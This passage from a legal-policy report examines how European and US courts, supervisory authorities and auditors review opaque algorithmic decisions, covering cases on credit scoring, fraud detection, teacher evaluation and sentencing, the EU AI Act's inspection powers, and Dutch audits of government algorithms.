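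Two days after the judgment, Thönnes (2022) took a position between these views in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. He read the ban as covering systems that change their criteria with no human involvement, systems too opaque for an effective remedy, or perhaps only systems with both faults, rather than self-learning algorithms in general. He thought it might cover most AI software then available, but warned that security agencies could avoid it by choosing systems that mix learning with human intervention. Thönnes had worked for GFF on a similar case and believed the Court should have annulled the directive, so he had no obvious motive for playing down the ban.

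In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Janneke Gerards calls paragraph 194 ambiguous. She thinks it allows machine learning to set the criteria only under very strict conditions. She also explains that developers may not want to freeze a model because it reflects only the data it was trained on and soon loses relevance if it cannot adapt to new data. A model that keeps learning stays up to date, but the people in charge can easily stop understanding how it works.

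An office might try to solve this problem by retraining its model every month and having a manager approve each version. Suppose the manager tests the new version on 10,000 old cases and it gets 94% of them right. Because a person reviews every change, the office would probably satisfy the wording of paragraph 194. But the manager still does not know why the new version refuses an applicant whom last month's version would have accepted. In France, the Council required the authority to have enough control over the algorithm to give an explanation, and she could not explain the change she approved.

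The most convincing reading is that frozen models fall outside the ban on self-learning but are still subject to the duty to explain. A caseworker could read any saved version of a points table that adjusted its five numbers every night, even though the table would be self-learning. The 500 decision trees might stay the same for years and still be impossible for her to follow. The Federal Constitutional Court observed that even rigidly programmed systems can be "largely beyond scrutiny" for users and the people affected. It required lawmakers to provide a protective legal framework for intrusive methods of this kind, but did not ban them.

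Later law has not settled the dispute. In May 2023 France's Conseil constitutionnel ruled on a trial of algorithms that scan security camera footage for suspicious events, which the government wanted for the Paris Olympics. The file published with the decision lists the 2018 ruling among the Council's precedents on algorithms. The Council accepted the trial, noting that people would keep permanent control over how the algorithms were developed and changed. Such software usually depends on machine learning, so the Council evidently does not object to training as such. However, the law prohibited individual decisions based on the software alone, so the judges did not have to decide whether a system that no one can explain, but that no longer changes, may refuse somebody a benefit.

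The EU's AI Act allows self-learning even in high-risk systems. If a provider describes the planned changes in advance, they do not count as a substantial modification that would require a new assessment. The Act probably does not override the French ban, because the GDPR leaves such safeguards to national law.

### Whether a human signature is enough

An office with a self-revising program could get around the French ban by having a caseworker approve each refusal and then arguing that the program only supports her decisions. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, questions how much people really contribute to decisions that offices call "partially automated". The experiments on human reviewers support that doubt. Few people complain to the ombudsman about the algorithms, because they see the result of a decision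 but not how it was made.

The SCHUFA judgment probably narrowed the loophole, because it extended the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to some scores, and the French provision is an exception to that rule. If caseworkers sign nearly every refusal without checking anything, a French judge has good reason to ignore the signatures and apply the 2018 conditions. Even if the judge accepts the signatures, the administration still has transparency duties. According to the ombudsman's report, these also apply when an algorithm only helps an official to decide.

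The CJEU ruled out self-learning systems for screening passengers partly because they could make human review pointless. The directive already requires a person to review every match, so adding a reviewer would not help a police unit comply with the ruling. The court's argument depends on whether the reviewer can properly assess a match, whereas the French ban applies only if the algorithm was the sole basis for the decision.

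Officials did more than approve the software's passenger matches. According to figures the CJEU cited, they found that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. A high share of false matches is almost unavoidable when offenders are rare. If one passenger in a million is a serious criminal and the software wrongly flags one innocent passenger in a thousand, 100 million passengers will produce about 100,000 false matches and at most 100 correct ones.

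In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula doubt that officials who face thousands of false matches can examine them meaningfully. The Court told member states to write clear and objective criteria for the review but gave little guidance on what the criteria should be. Gerards adds that officials have prejudices of their own. She trusts the Court's other safeguards, such as accurate records and access for judges and supervisors, more than individual review.

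On paper, Italian law requires more than a person's signature on an automated decision. Under the 2019 case law, someone in the process must be able to check, validate or contradict the decision. In ruling no. 4857, quoted in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025), the Council of State later distinguished algorithmic decisions from those in which an algorithm merely supports a person. It said that supported decisions remain "rigorously" in human hands and saw the computer as a traditional office aid. The word "rigorously" suggests that a decision would not count as supported if a caseworker signed whatever the program recommended. But offices now have a reason to describe their programs as support, and an applicant may find it hard to prove otherwise.

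The German judges asked for evidence that is harder to fake. They considered it essential that the police write down, in each case, why they are analysing particular data to prevent particular crimes, so that data protection officers can check. This rule covers the decision to run an analysis, not its result, but a benefits office could apply the same idea to refusals. A caseworker who had to give her own reason could write that three months of rent receipts were missing, but she could not give one if all she had was a score of 0.83.

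## How courts review a decision made with an opaque system

A housing benefit applicant who challenges a refusal in court has to find out that a program scored her, obtain the reasons and records, and show that the refusal was unlawful or wrong. The judge then has to find an order that helps her. *Safeguarding the Right to an Effective Remedy in Algorithmic Multi-Governance Systems* (Jan, 2023) quotes EU case law requiring that the judge have the power "to consider all the issues of fact and of law that are relevant". The judge cannot exercise that power in practice if nobody in the courtroom knows why the program gave her a score of 0.83.

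### Showing that a score led to the decision

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them and whether it uses that data to make automated decisions about them. If it does, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. This is the main legal tool for people who suspect that a program scored them. It works less well when one company calculates the score and another uses it, as in the SCHUFA case, because the applicant has to prove what happened between the two companies.

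In April 2021, an Austrian man asked a credit agency for his data. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had looked up his score, using software that could automatically stop customers with poor scores from paying by invoice or in instalments. A lower court held that the agency owed him an explanation because its scores strongly affected how clients treated their customers. The agency appealed, arguing that it should not have to explain a decision it might have influenced "somehow, somewhere, at some time". In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned the judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about him. He still had no final ruling more than five years after his first request.

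The court had a point, since someone who was not refused anything has nothing to contest. But a customer whose screen doesn't offer payment by invoice may never realise that this is an automated refusal. To prove the refusal, he would need evidence of what another company's software did on a particular day in 2019, and that company may have deleted it.

German courts have differed on who must prove that a score was decisive. In April 2025 a regional court presumed that when a company pays for an agency's scores, the score was decisive for what the company did, unless someone proves otherwise (LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025)). This puts the burden of proof on the businesses, which have the records. Three months later an appeal court in Munich expected the claimant to show a decision based largely on the score (OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch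 gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025)). The Bayreuth presumption would help a woman with a refusal letter more than the Austrian mail-order customer, because it still requires a decision by the company that bought the score. The German consumer federation wants lawmakers to establish a general presumption that scores are decisive (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025)).

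The speed of a decision can reveal that it was automated. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a customer whose online application an Austrian energy supplier confirmed and then rejected within about a minute. Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. The benefit applicant's letter took a week, so she can't rely on speed, but she could ask for the log that shows how long the caseworker had her file open.

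### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case on getting reasons for an automated decision began with a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused the customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, the agency disclosed little and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It did tell her that its system had rated her credit as particularly good, which made the refusal harder to understand. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the administrative court in Vienna that later dealt with the case, thought this information was very probably false.

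The data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK an explanation, and the agency appealed. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court gave the agency two weeks to explain the logic of the assessment or adequately justify why it could not. The agency sent nothing further. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city refused in January 2020 on the grounds that the agency had already said enough. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien pointed out that an enforcement office may not decide whether a final judgment was right.

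The Vienna judges now had to enforce the order themselves, and to do that they had to specify exactly what the agency must hand over. Since "meaningful information about the logic involved" is too vague for this purpose, they appointed a university professor as an expert. The professor's report, from February 2022, listed the minimum that CK would need:

- the facts about her that the agency had used as factors
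- a formula that produced her actual score when someone put her numbers into it
- the number that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different facts receive the same number.

The ranges show a person how close she was to a different result. If an agency gives 5 points to anyone who has lived at an address for less than two years and 12 points to everyone else, a woman who moved in 23 months ago can see that she would have received 7 more points after one more month there.

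The expert also wanted a way to check that the agency was telling the truth. The agency would have to list at least 100 other people it had scored with the same formula, from the six months before and after CK's assessment. It would then document all of those calculations, or at least 25 chosen by the court. If the results raised doubts, an expert would get access to the agency's computers.

This check matters because an agency could make up a simple formula that happens to produce one person's score. Suppose a false formula gives the right result for nine people in ten. If the court checks the formula on 25 people chosen at random, it has a 7% chance ($0.9^{25}$) of finding no error. With 100 people, the chance falls to about 0.003%.

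A court could use the same test on a model too complex to read, because the test only compares results. The first list is harder to apply because it assumes that each factor has its own number, as in a points table. An agency that used 500 decision trees would have no such number to report.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether CK had a right to all this. On 27 February 2025, the CJEU answered that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough. The algorithm by itself would not be enough either, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (recent-ecl, 2025) adds that a detailed description of every step fails for the same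 reason.

The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Lawyers disagree about the value of such counterfactual explanations. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes them as a good method. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, questions whether they explain an AI system's output well enough.

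The professor wanted CK to be able to recalculate the score, while the CJEU wanted her to understand it well enough to contest the decision. CK could easily understand a sentence such as "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for another month", but she couldn't tell whether it was true. The professor's formula and its 100 comparison cases would let her check, but most people could not use them without help. A court could sensibly order a short explanation for the customer and a technical file for an expert. The company would then have to give an explanation that the technical file supports.

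### When the answer is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied a person access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

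CK might therefore win and still not see the evidence. recent-ecl's commentary calls the judgment a first step, because consumers have no right of direct access to the protected information. Palazzo warns that the balancing could make it harder to hold anyone accountable, and argues that trade secrets should justify refusing an explanation only in exceptional cases. In *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects disputes about when and how companies should submit their secrets, and more work for the authorities.

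A judge who reads the file alone may also miss errors that the claimant would notice. If the program has mixed up the benefit applicant's records with those of a neighbour of the same name, she, unlike the judge, will recognise the neighbour's debts. The court could show her all her own data and withhold only the formula, or let an expert on her side read the formula under a duty of confidentiality. Either would still protect the company from its competitors, which is the purpose of trade secret protection.

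### What the Austrian courts did next

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. The judgment also affected other cases. Twelve days later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies about the right to an explanation.

On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for another claimant against a credit agency. It was apparently the same agency, since both court records mention a merger on 29 September 2021. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency had denied making automated decisions or holding specific scores for the claimant. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies two scores for the claimant in 2016 and 2018, a 2.02 and a "traffic light" score of 2, both meaning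 very good credit. The agency also claimed trade secrecy but did not submit the secrets to the judges despite repeated requests. The court rejected the secrecy claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain.

Probably the most useful effect of the CJEU's judgment is that a company can no longer end the argument by claiming a trade secret. The judge can ask to see the secret and rule against the company if it refuses.

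After resisting for years, a company may finally send an explanation and ask the court to drop the case as pointless. In December, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) held that it could not simply drop one such case, brought by the data protection authority, because the authority maintained that the late explanation was still incomplete.

### Who loses when the judge can't see how a system works

Some facts may remain unknown even after a disclosure order, and the burden of proof then determines who loses. If the applicant has to prove that the program was wrong, she loses whenever no one can explain it, whereas the office loses if it has to prove that its refusal was justified. Five cases from the Netherlands, Italy and the United States show how much the burden of proof affects the outcome.

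The Dutch government's AERIUS software calculates how much nitrogen a project, such as a larger cattle farm, will deposit on protected nature. Environmental groups challenged some of the permits that officials had granted using its results, but they could not fully check the calculations because the government had not disclosed all the choices, data and assumptions behind them. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled that such software can become a black box that puts objectors at an unfair disadvantage. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied a similar standard to automated property valuations for tax.

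In the AERIUS case, the state had to bear the consequences of its software's opacity. Publication was a workable remedy because AERIUS models a physical process with assumptions that scientists can discuss, such as how far ammonia travels from a barn. Publication would work less well for a set of decision trees, because experts can hardly argue about a single number in them.

The Dutch government was more secretive about SyRI, a fraud-detection system that linked data from many public bodies. The District Court of The Hague overturned the law governing SyRI in 2020. The government told the court that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but it would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the government's description. People whom the system flagged were not automatically told,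 so hardly anyone could have brought an individual case.

The court asked whether the law that allowed SyRI had enough safeguards to justify the intrusion into people's private lives under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It did not assume that SyRI was inaccurate or discriminatory. The state has to justify such an intrusion, so the lack of transparency counted against it. The state lost and did not appeal.

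In the Bologna case, discrimination law shifted the burden of proof to the food-delivery company, Deliveroo. The company ranked its riders by reliability and by how often they worked at busy times, and higher-ranked riders could book their shifts earlier in the week. A rider who cancelled a shift less than 24 hours ahead was rated less reliable, whether they had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike. Trade unions sued. In European discrimination cases, claimants need only establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant then has to prove that there was none. Deliveroo could not prove this because it had kept its calculations secret.

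The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling. The judge could find the flaw without seeing the calculation because outsiders could tell that the company had chosen to ignore why riders were absent. A benefits applicant could use the same approach by showing, for example, that a program refuses far more foreign citizens than nationals with similar files. But she would need statistics about other applicants, which usually only the office has.

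The Houston school district in Texas used scores from a private company, SAS, to judge its teachers, who could lose their jobs over low scores. The program compared how much a teacher's students improved on tests with how much improvement it had predicted. SAS kept the method secret even from the district. Teachers could not check whether a typing error or a bug in the code had made their scores wrong. Each score also depended on other teachers' scores, so correcting one could change the rest.

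In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district was denying them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something such as a job. He rejected their claim that the scores were too irrational for the district to use at all. His reasoning on secrecy comes close to the limit that Mijatović proposed two years later. SAS could keep its trade secrets, he wrote, but a court should overturn a public body's policy of using a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process. The case settled before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, and it paid $237,000 towards their legal costs.

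In Wisconsin, a judge referred to Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, saying that he could check the questionnaire answers that went into the formula and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed the use of COMPAS as long as it does not determine the sentence and judges receive written warnings, including that the maker keeps the method secret and that studies have raised doubts about how COMPAS classifies minority offenders.

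Neither Loomis nor the judges could see how COMPAS weighed his answers. This put Loomis at a disadvantage, because Wisconsin law requires a defendant who wants a new sentence on the grounds of inaccurate information to show that the information was inaccurate and that the judge relied on it. He could hardly show that a formula was inaccurate without seeing it. The warnings are a weak substitute for seeing the formula, since a warning did little to help the professionals who worked with a discriminatory AI in the European Commission's experiment.

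The Houston teachers' challenge got further than Loomis's, even though his liberty was at stake. The main difference is that the Houston scores could by themselves lead to a teacher's dismissal, while a judge formally decided Loomis's sentence. The Wisconsin court treated that judge as the safeguard, although the judge knew no more about the formula than Loomis did.

### What the court can order

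A court that finds a refusal unlawful often cancels it and tells the office to decide again. If the fault was a missing explanation, the office can run the same program, add an explanation to the letter and refuse the applicant again. The applicant benefits more if the judge forbids the office to use the program's score or, where the law allows it, decides the claim directly from her rent receipts.

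Orders that protect one person usually leave the system running. In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde ruled on the case of the customer who had been refused an energy contract within a minute. It barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent, according to the privacy group noyb (2025), which had supported his complaint. It also gave the agency four weeks to disclose which data and statistical principles it used and how much each input mattered (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). But the authority rejected his request to stop the energy supplier from making automated decisions about contracts. Because the order covers only his data, other customers can still be scored and refused in the same way.

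Judges can be cautious about general orders. The Munich appeal court held that a claimant seeking a declaration that automated scoring is unlawful had to make clear whether he meant particular past scores or all future scoring. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a German court found that SCHUFA had to explain its scores. The court let the regulator choose the remedy but said that the regulator had to act. This restraint is reasonable when the court has heard about only one customer, but it means that a company can lose a series of individual cases and change little.

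The rulings with the widest effect came from cases that organisations brought or joined. The SyRI claimants included civil rights groups and a trade union federation, and their win removed the law for everyone. The Houston teachers sued through their union. In June 2026 noyb invited people to join a class action, a single case for many claimants, against the Austrian credit agency CRIF. In *Secret scoring* (2026), noyb alleges that for 90% of the people affected, CRIF's score is based mainly on address, gender and age. A court that hears many such claims together can look for a pattern that would not be visible in any single file, and the possible damages give the company a better reason to change the system.

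### Cost, delay and expertise

CK was fighting over a phone contract worth €120 a year. If an expert charged €200 an hour and needed 40 hours to examine a scoring system, the bill would be €8,000, more than 66 times that amount. Few people would start such a case with their own money. People who go to court often have the support of a union or campaign group, so which systems judges review depends partly on which ones these groups choose to challenge.

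Delay is at least as serious a problem. The agency had two weeks to answer CK in October 2019, but the CJEU took more than five years to rule on what the answer should contain. Meanwhile, the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) suspended another claimant's case to wait for the ruling, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof suspended one of its own cases for the same reason. The claimant who won in May 2025 had complained in December 2018. noyb's *C038 CRIF, AZ Direct* lists a complaint about credit data as pending after more than four years. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further request to the CJEU about automated credit scoring, so more delay is likely.

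The applicant cannot wait five years for help with her rent, so she should ask at the start for provisional payments, if national law allows them. The office may also replace the model in that time, so she should also ask at the start for an order that preserves the old version and her data.

Some judges doubt their own ability to understand the technology. In *Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The lawyers on both sides could not answer many of the judges' questions about it. She also thought the majority was wrong to turn down the maker's request to file a brief.

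Judges have long decided cases about medicine, engineering and DNA without being able to do the science themselves. They appoint experts or hear experts called by the parties. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether anyone can test an expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether specialists generally accept it. A judge can ask the same questions about a fraud-detection model without being able to follow its decision trees.

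There is good evidence that experts can find problems nobody else has noticed. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's crime laboratory to show a defence expert the source code of a program for analysing mixed DNA samples. ProPublica reported the following year that the expert had found the program dropped some data from its calculations, in ways its users might not know about. An expert can also turn a vague right to information into a test that a company can fail, as the Vienna professor's plan to compare 100 scores does.

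The reply is convincing about secrecy but only partly convincing about complexity. A laboratory can test a DNA program on samples whose contributors it knows. An expert can similarly test a fraud model on old cases and report that 83 of every 100 people with the applicant's score had committed fraud. That figure helps a judge decide whether the office should use the model at all. The judge cannot use it to determine whether the applicant is one of the other 17, and no expert can find that out by studying the model for longer.

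The burden of proof can settle the case even then. If the office has to justify the refusal and has only a prediction that no one can explain, the judge can rule for the applicant without understanding the model. That is fair to the applicant, because the office chose the program. If courts applied this rule to every opaque system, it would also stop some accurate ones, as a fixed limit on complexity would. The rule suits a benefits office better than a hospital, because the office can go back to the receipts and make a decision it can explain.

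The remaining obstacle is deference, since judges often accept a public body's technical assessment unless it is clearly unreasonable. In a 1983 nuclear waste case, the US Supreme Court held that courts must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own field at the frontiers of science. The CJEU defers less. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, it accepted that the European Commission has some discretion in complex economic matters, but required judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion.

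The usual argument for deference is that the public body knows more than the judge, and it doesn't apply when the body does not understand the system it used. A nuclear regulator employs physicists who can defend their prediction. The Houston school district, however, did not know how SAS calculated its scores, and a benefits office that has only bought a fraud program knows little more about it than the applicant does.

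## Supervisory authorities and public auditors

A court usually reviews one refusal, and only after somebody has sued. A supervisory authority can inspect a program without waiting for a complaint, examine thousands of refusals together and order an office to stop using the program. Public auditors, who check how government bodies work and spend money, can examine as many cases, but they normally publish findings instead of issuing orders.

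Some patterns of error show up only when many decisions are checked. Suppose that a benefits office uses a program to decide claims, and that 8% of its refusals of immigrants are wrong, compared with 4% of its other refusals. An applicant can't find this out from her own file. If inspectors recheck 50 refusals from each group, they will find about four errors among the immigrants' refusals and two among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they recheck 500 from each, they will find about 40 and 20. If the program were equally accurate for both groups, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one check in a hundred.

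The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a fraud score based on a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Any caseworker could have followed the score, and it did not use ethnic origin. Researchers could detect its main fault only by comparing DUO's selections with national statistics. The comparison showed that the score had disproportionately selected students with a non-European background. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had discriminated.

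### An inspection from notification to order

If a benefits office in the EU starts using a new fraud-detection program in 2028, when the AI Act's postponed duties will apply, a *market surveillance authority* will be responsible for inspecting it. EU countries already use these authorities to keep unsafe toys and machines off the market. Their powers under the Act appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the Act with the July 2026 changes.

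An inspection can begin with a complaint from any person or organisation, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. It can also begin with a report from the provider, who must report serious incidents, including violations of fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning about them. The provider may not alter the program in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authority. Public offices must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which anyone can search, so inspectors can find programs that nobody has complained about.

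The authority then collects evidence. Article 74 gives it full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the program, by remote connection if necessary. Under an older EU regulation on product safety checks, it can also make unannounced visits and obtain a product under a false identity. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has found other tests are not enough.

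That restriction matters less than it may seem, because inspectors can learn more about a complex model by running it than by reading its code. They could take 1,000 real files, change only the applicant's nationality and count how many scores differ. Even if none do, nationality may still affect scores through related facts such as address, so inspectors would also need to compare error rates between groups. Article 74 does not mention the model's weights, although inspectors could argue that their general power to demand technical information covers them.

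If the inspectors find a risk to fundamental rights, they must bring in the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Article 77 lets these bodies obtain the documents they need, but since the Omnibus they have to request the documents from the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't show whether the program discriminates, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test and can take part in it. The equality body therefore depends on the authority's staff and timetable.

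When the authority finds that the program breaks the Act, it must order the provider or the office to correct or withdraw the program, normally within 15 working days. If they fail to act, the authority can ban the program from the national market, and other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. Under Article 82, as adopted in 2024, the authority can also demand changes to a program that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights. An inspector could try to use that article against a lawful program that nobody can explain.

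Under Article 79, which governs these orders, the authority cannot reverse an individual refusal. The applicant still has to appeal, although an official finding that the program was unlawful would help her a great deal.

The inspection is more complicated if the office's AI assistant comes from the company that built the underlying language model. The Omnibus generally made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for supervising such companies, while the national authority still supervises the benefits office. National inspectors who suspect the company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to investigate, but may wait four months to hear whether it will.

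All of this happens after the program is in use. The AI Act gives authorities a smaller role beforehand, since providers of welfare systems check their own compliance. An authority must still approve a provider's plan to test a high-risk system on real people, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The GDPR goes further in one respect, because an office must consult the data protection authority before it starts if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. The authority then has eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases.

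### Powers and authorities in December 2026

The inspection powers have formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). But the right to see training data and source code covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify welfare systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An inspector who visits a benefits office today can check little under the Act beyond whether the program is prohibited, as certain kinds of social scoring are.

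Many EU countries also had no supervisory authority in place. Article 70 of the AI Act required them to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found most of them behind schedule. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states.

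When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that follows the Act's implementation, counted again in June 2026, nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that approves product testers, 12 had partly done so, and six had named neither. All 27 had listed their fundamental rights bodies, from one in Hungary to 20 in Germany. Germany's law on AI supervision took effect on 29 July, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026).

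Countries have made very different choices:

| Country | Market surveillance authority | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Network Agency, in the central role | Law in force, July 2026 |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | Appointed |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Appointed |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Appointed |
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities | Draft law, April 2026 |
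| Spain | AESIA, a new agency, with sectoral bodies | Related draft law pending, June 2026 |
| Austria | None | Not appointed, June 2026 |

It is unclear how many countries have appointed their supervisors. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as finished, based on a law from August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had yet to appoint a national supervisor. The 2025 law may have covered only the rules that applied at the time.

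### The impact assessment

An inspector would want to read the benefits office's human rights impact assessment before visiting, because it contains the office's own claims about the program. In the 2019 Recommendation, Mijatović also wanted an oversight body, a researcher or an auditor to conduct an external review of the model and of how staff enter the data and interpret the results.

Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require a similar assessment from public offices that use high-risk systems. The office must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require an external review. The article applies from the same postponed date as the other duties.

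An inspector can test each claim in the assessment. If the office promises that a caseworker examines every refusal, the inspector can ask for logs showing how long each file stayed open. If 980 out of 1,000 files were open for less than two minutes, the caseworkers' reviews offer little protection against wrong refusals.

Offices that assess themselves can miss the most important risk. The 2023 follow-up by the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights cites a 2020 case in which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that South Wales Police had not properly assessed its facial recognition software. The police had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not disclose the training data. The follow-up also cites a 2022 Swedish study, which found that public authorities had some awareness that AI could discriminate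 but did not systematically consider this in their risk analyses.

An outside reviewer might have asked the police for evidence on accuracy. Canada's Directive requires at least one expert to review any system above the lowest impact level before the system starts operating, and the department must publish the review or a summary. But if the office using the system chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer may be too lenient in the hope of getting another contract. Publishing the full review makes it easier for others to notice this.

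Mijatović stated in 2023 that the Netherlands had made impact assessments mandatory, and linked to a parliamentary motion as her source. A motion asks the government to act but is not a law. The Dutch government's auditors found that it had not carried out the motion consistently.

### The Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit is independent of the government and reports to parliament. Its first study of the subject, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), concluded that complex automated systems needed better scrutiny than ministers were giving them. The government had no list of basic requirements for an algorithm, so the auditors wrote one after consulting many public bodies. The list covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics.

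In 2022 they applied it to nine algorithms at nine organisations. They chose systems in current use that could seriously affect people or seemed likely to go wrong, and they included simple and complex ones from different fields. According to Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), three passed:

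| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether a person is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments for irregularities | Passed |
| Tax administration, benefits department | Helps decide housing benefit claims | Weak IT controls |
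| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide COVID-19 business support | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreement with contractor on responsibilities |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses passport photographs | Same, and could not verify the results itself |

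The Dutch housing benefit program pays automatically if an application meets all the conditions. If it doesn't, or if that is unclear, an official examines it. This reserves human review for people who might otherwise be denied the benefit. The program failed the audit because of poor IT security controls, not because the auditors found that it had refused the wrong people. Six of the nine audited organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. This is a serious fault because someone could alter a record unnoticed.

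An audit of this kind mostly checks whether an organisation has its system under control. It does not re-decide a sample of claims, so a program could pass and still make many mistakes. The auditors picked the nine algorithms partly for their risk, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all government algorithms would fail.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the problems. The auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with that promise. The auditors could only recommend that the responsible minister press both organisations to deal with the risks, whereas a market surveillance authority with full powers could have given them a deadline.

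The auditors also warned that switching an algorithm off carries risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An inspector who suspends a benefits algorithm should therefore ask who will process the claims without it.

A follow-up in October 2024 covered more systems in less depth. The central government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, including 120 in regular use and 167 in trials, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. Only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms, so an applicant who searched it for the program that scored her would probably not have found it.

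### A new agency in Spain and an existing one in the Netherlands

Spain set up AESIA, its AI supervision agency, in 2023. A separate agency can hire engineers for this one task, and it has no backlog of data protection complaints. But creating a new body takes time. In April 2026, AESIA's designation as a contact point was still awaiting final adoption, according to the Commission's list. In June, the law naming the authority that will approve product testers was still a draft. AESIA has autonomy but belongs to the department for digital transformation, which also promotes the use of AI.

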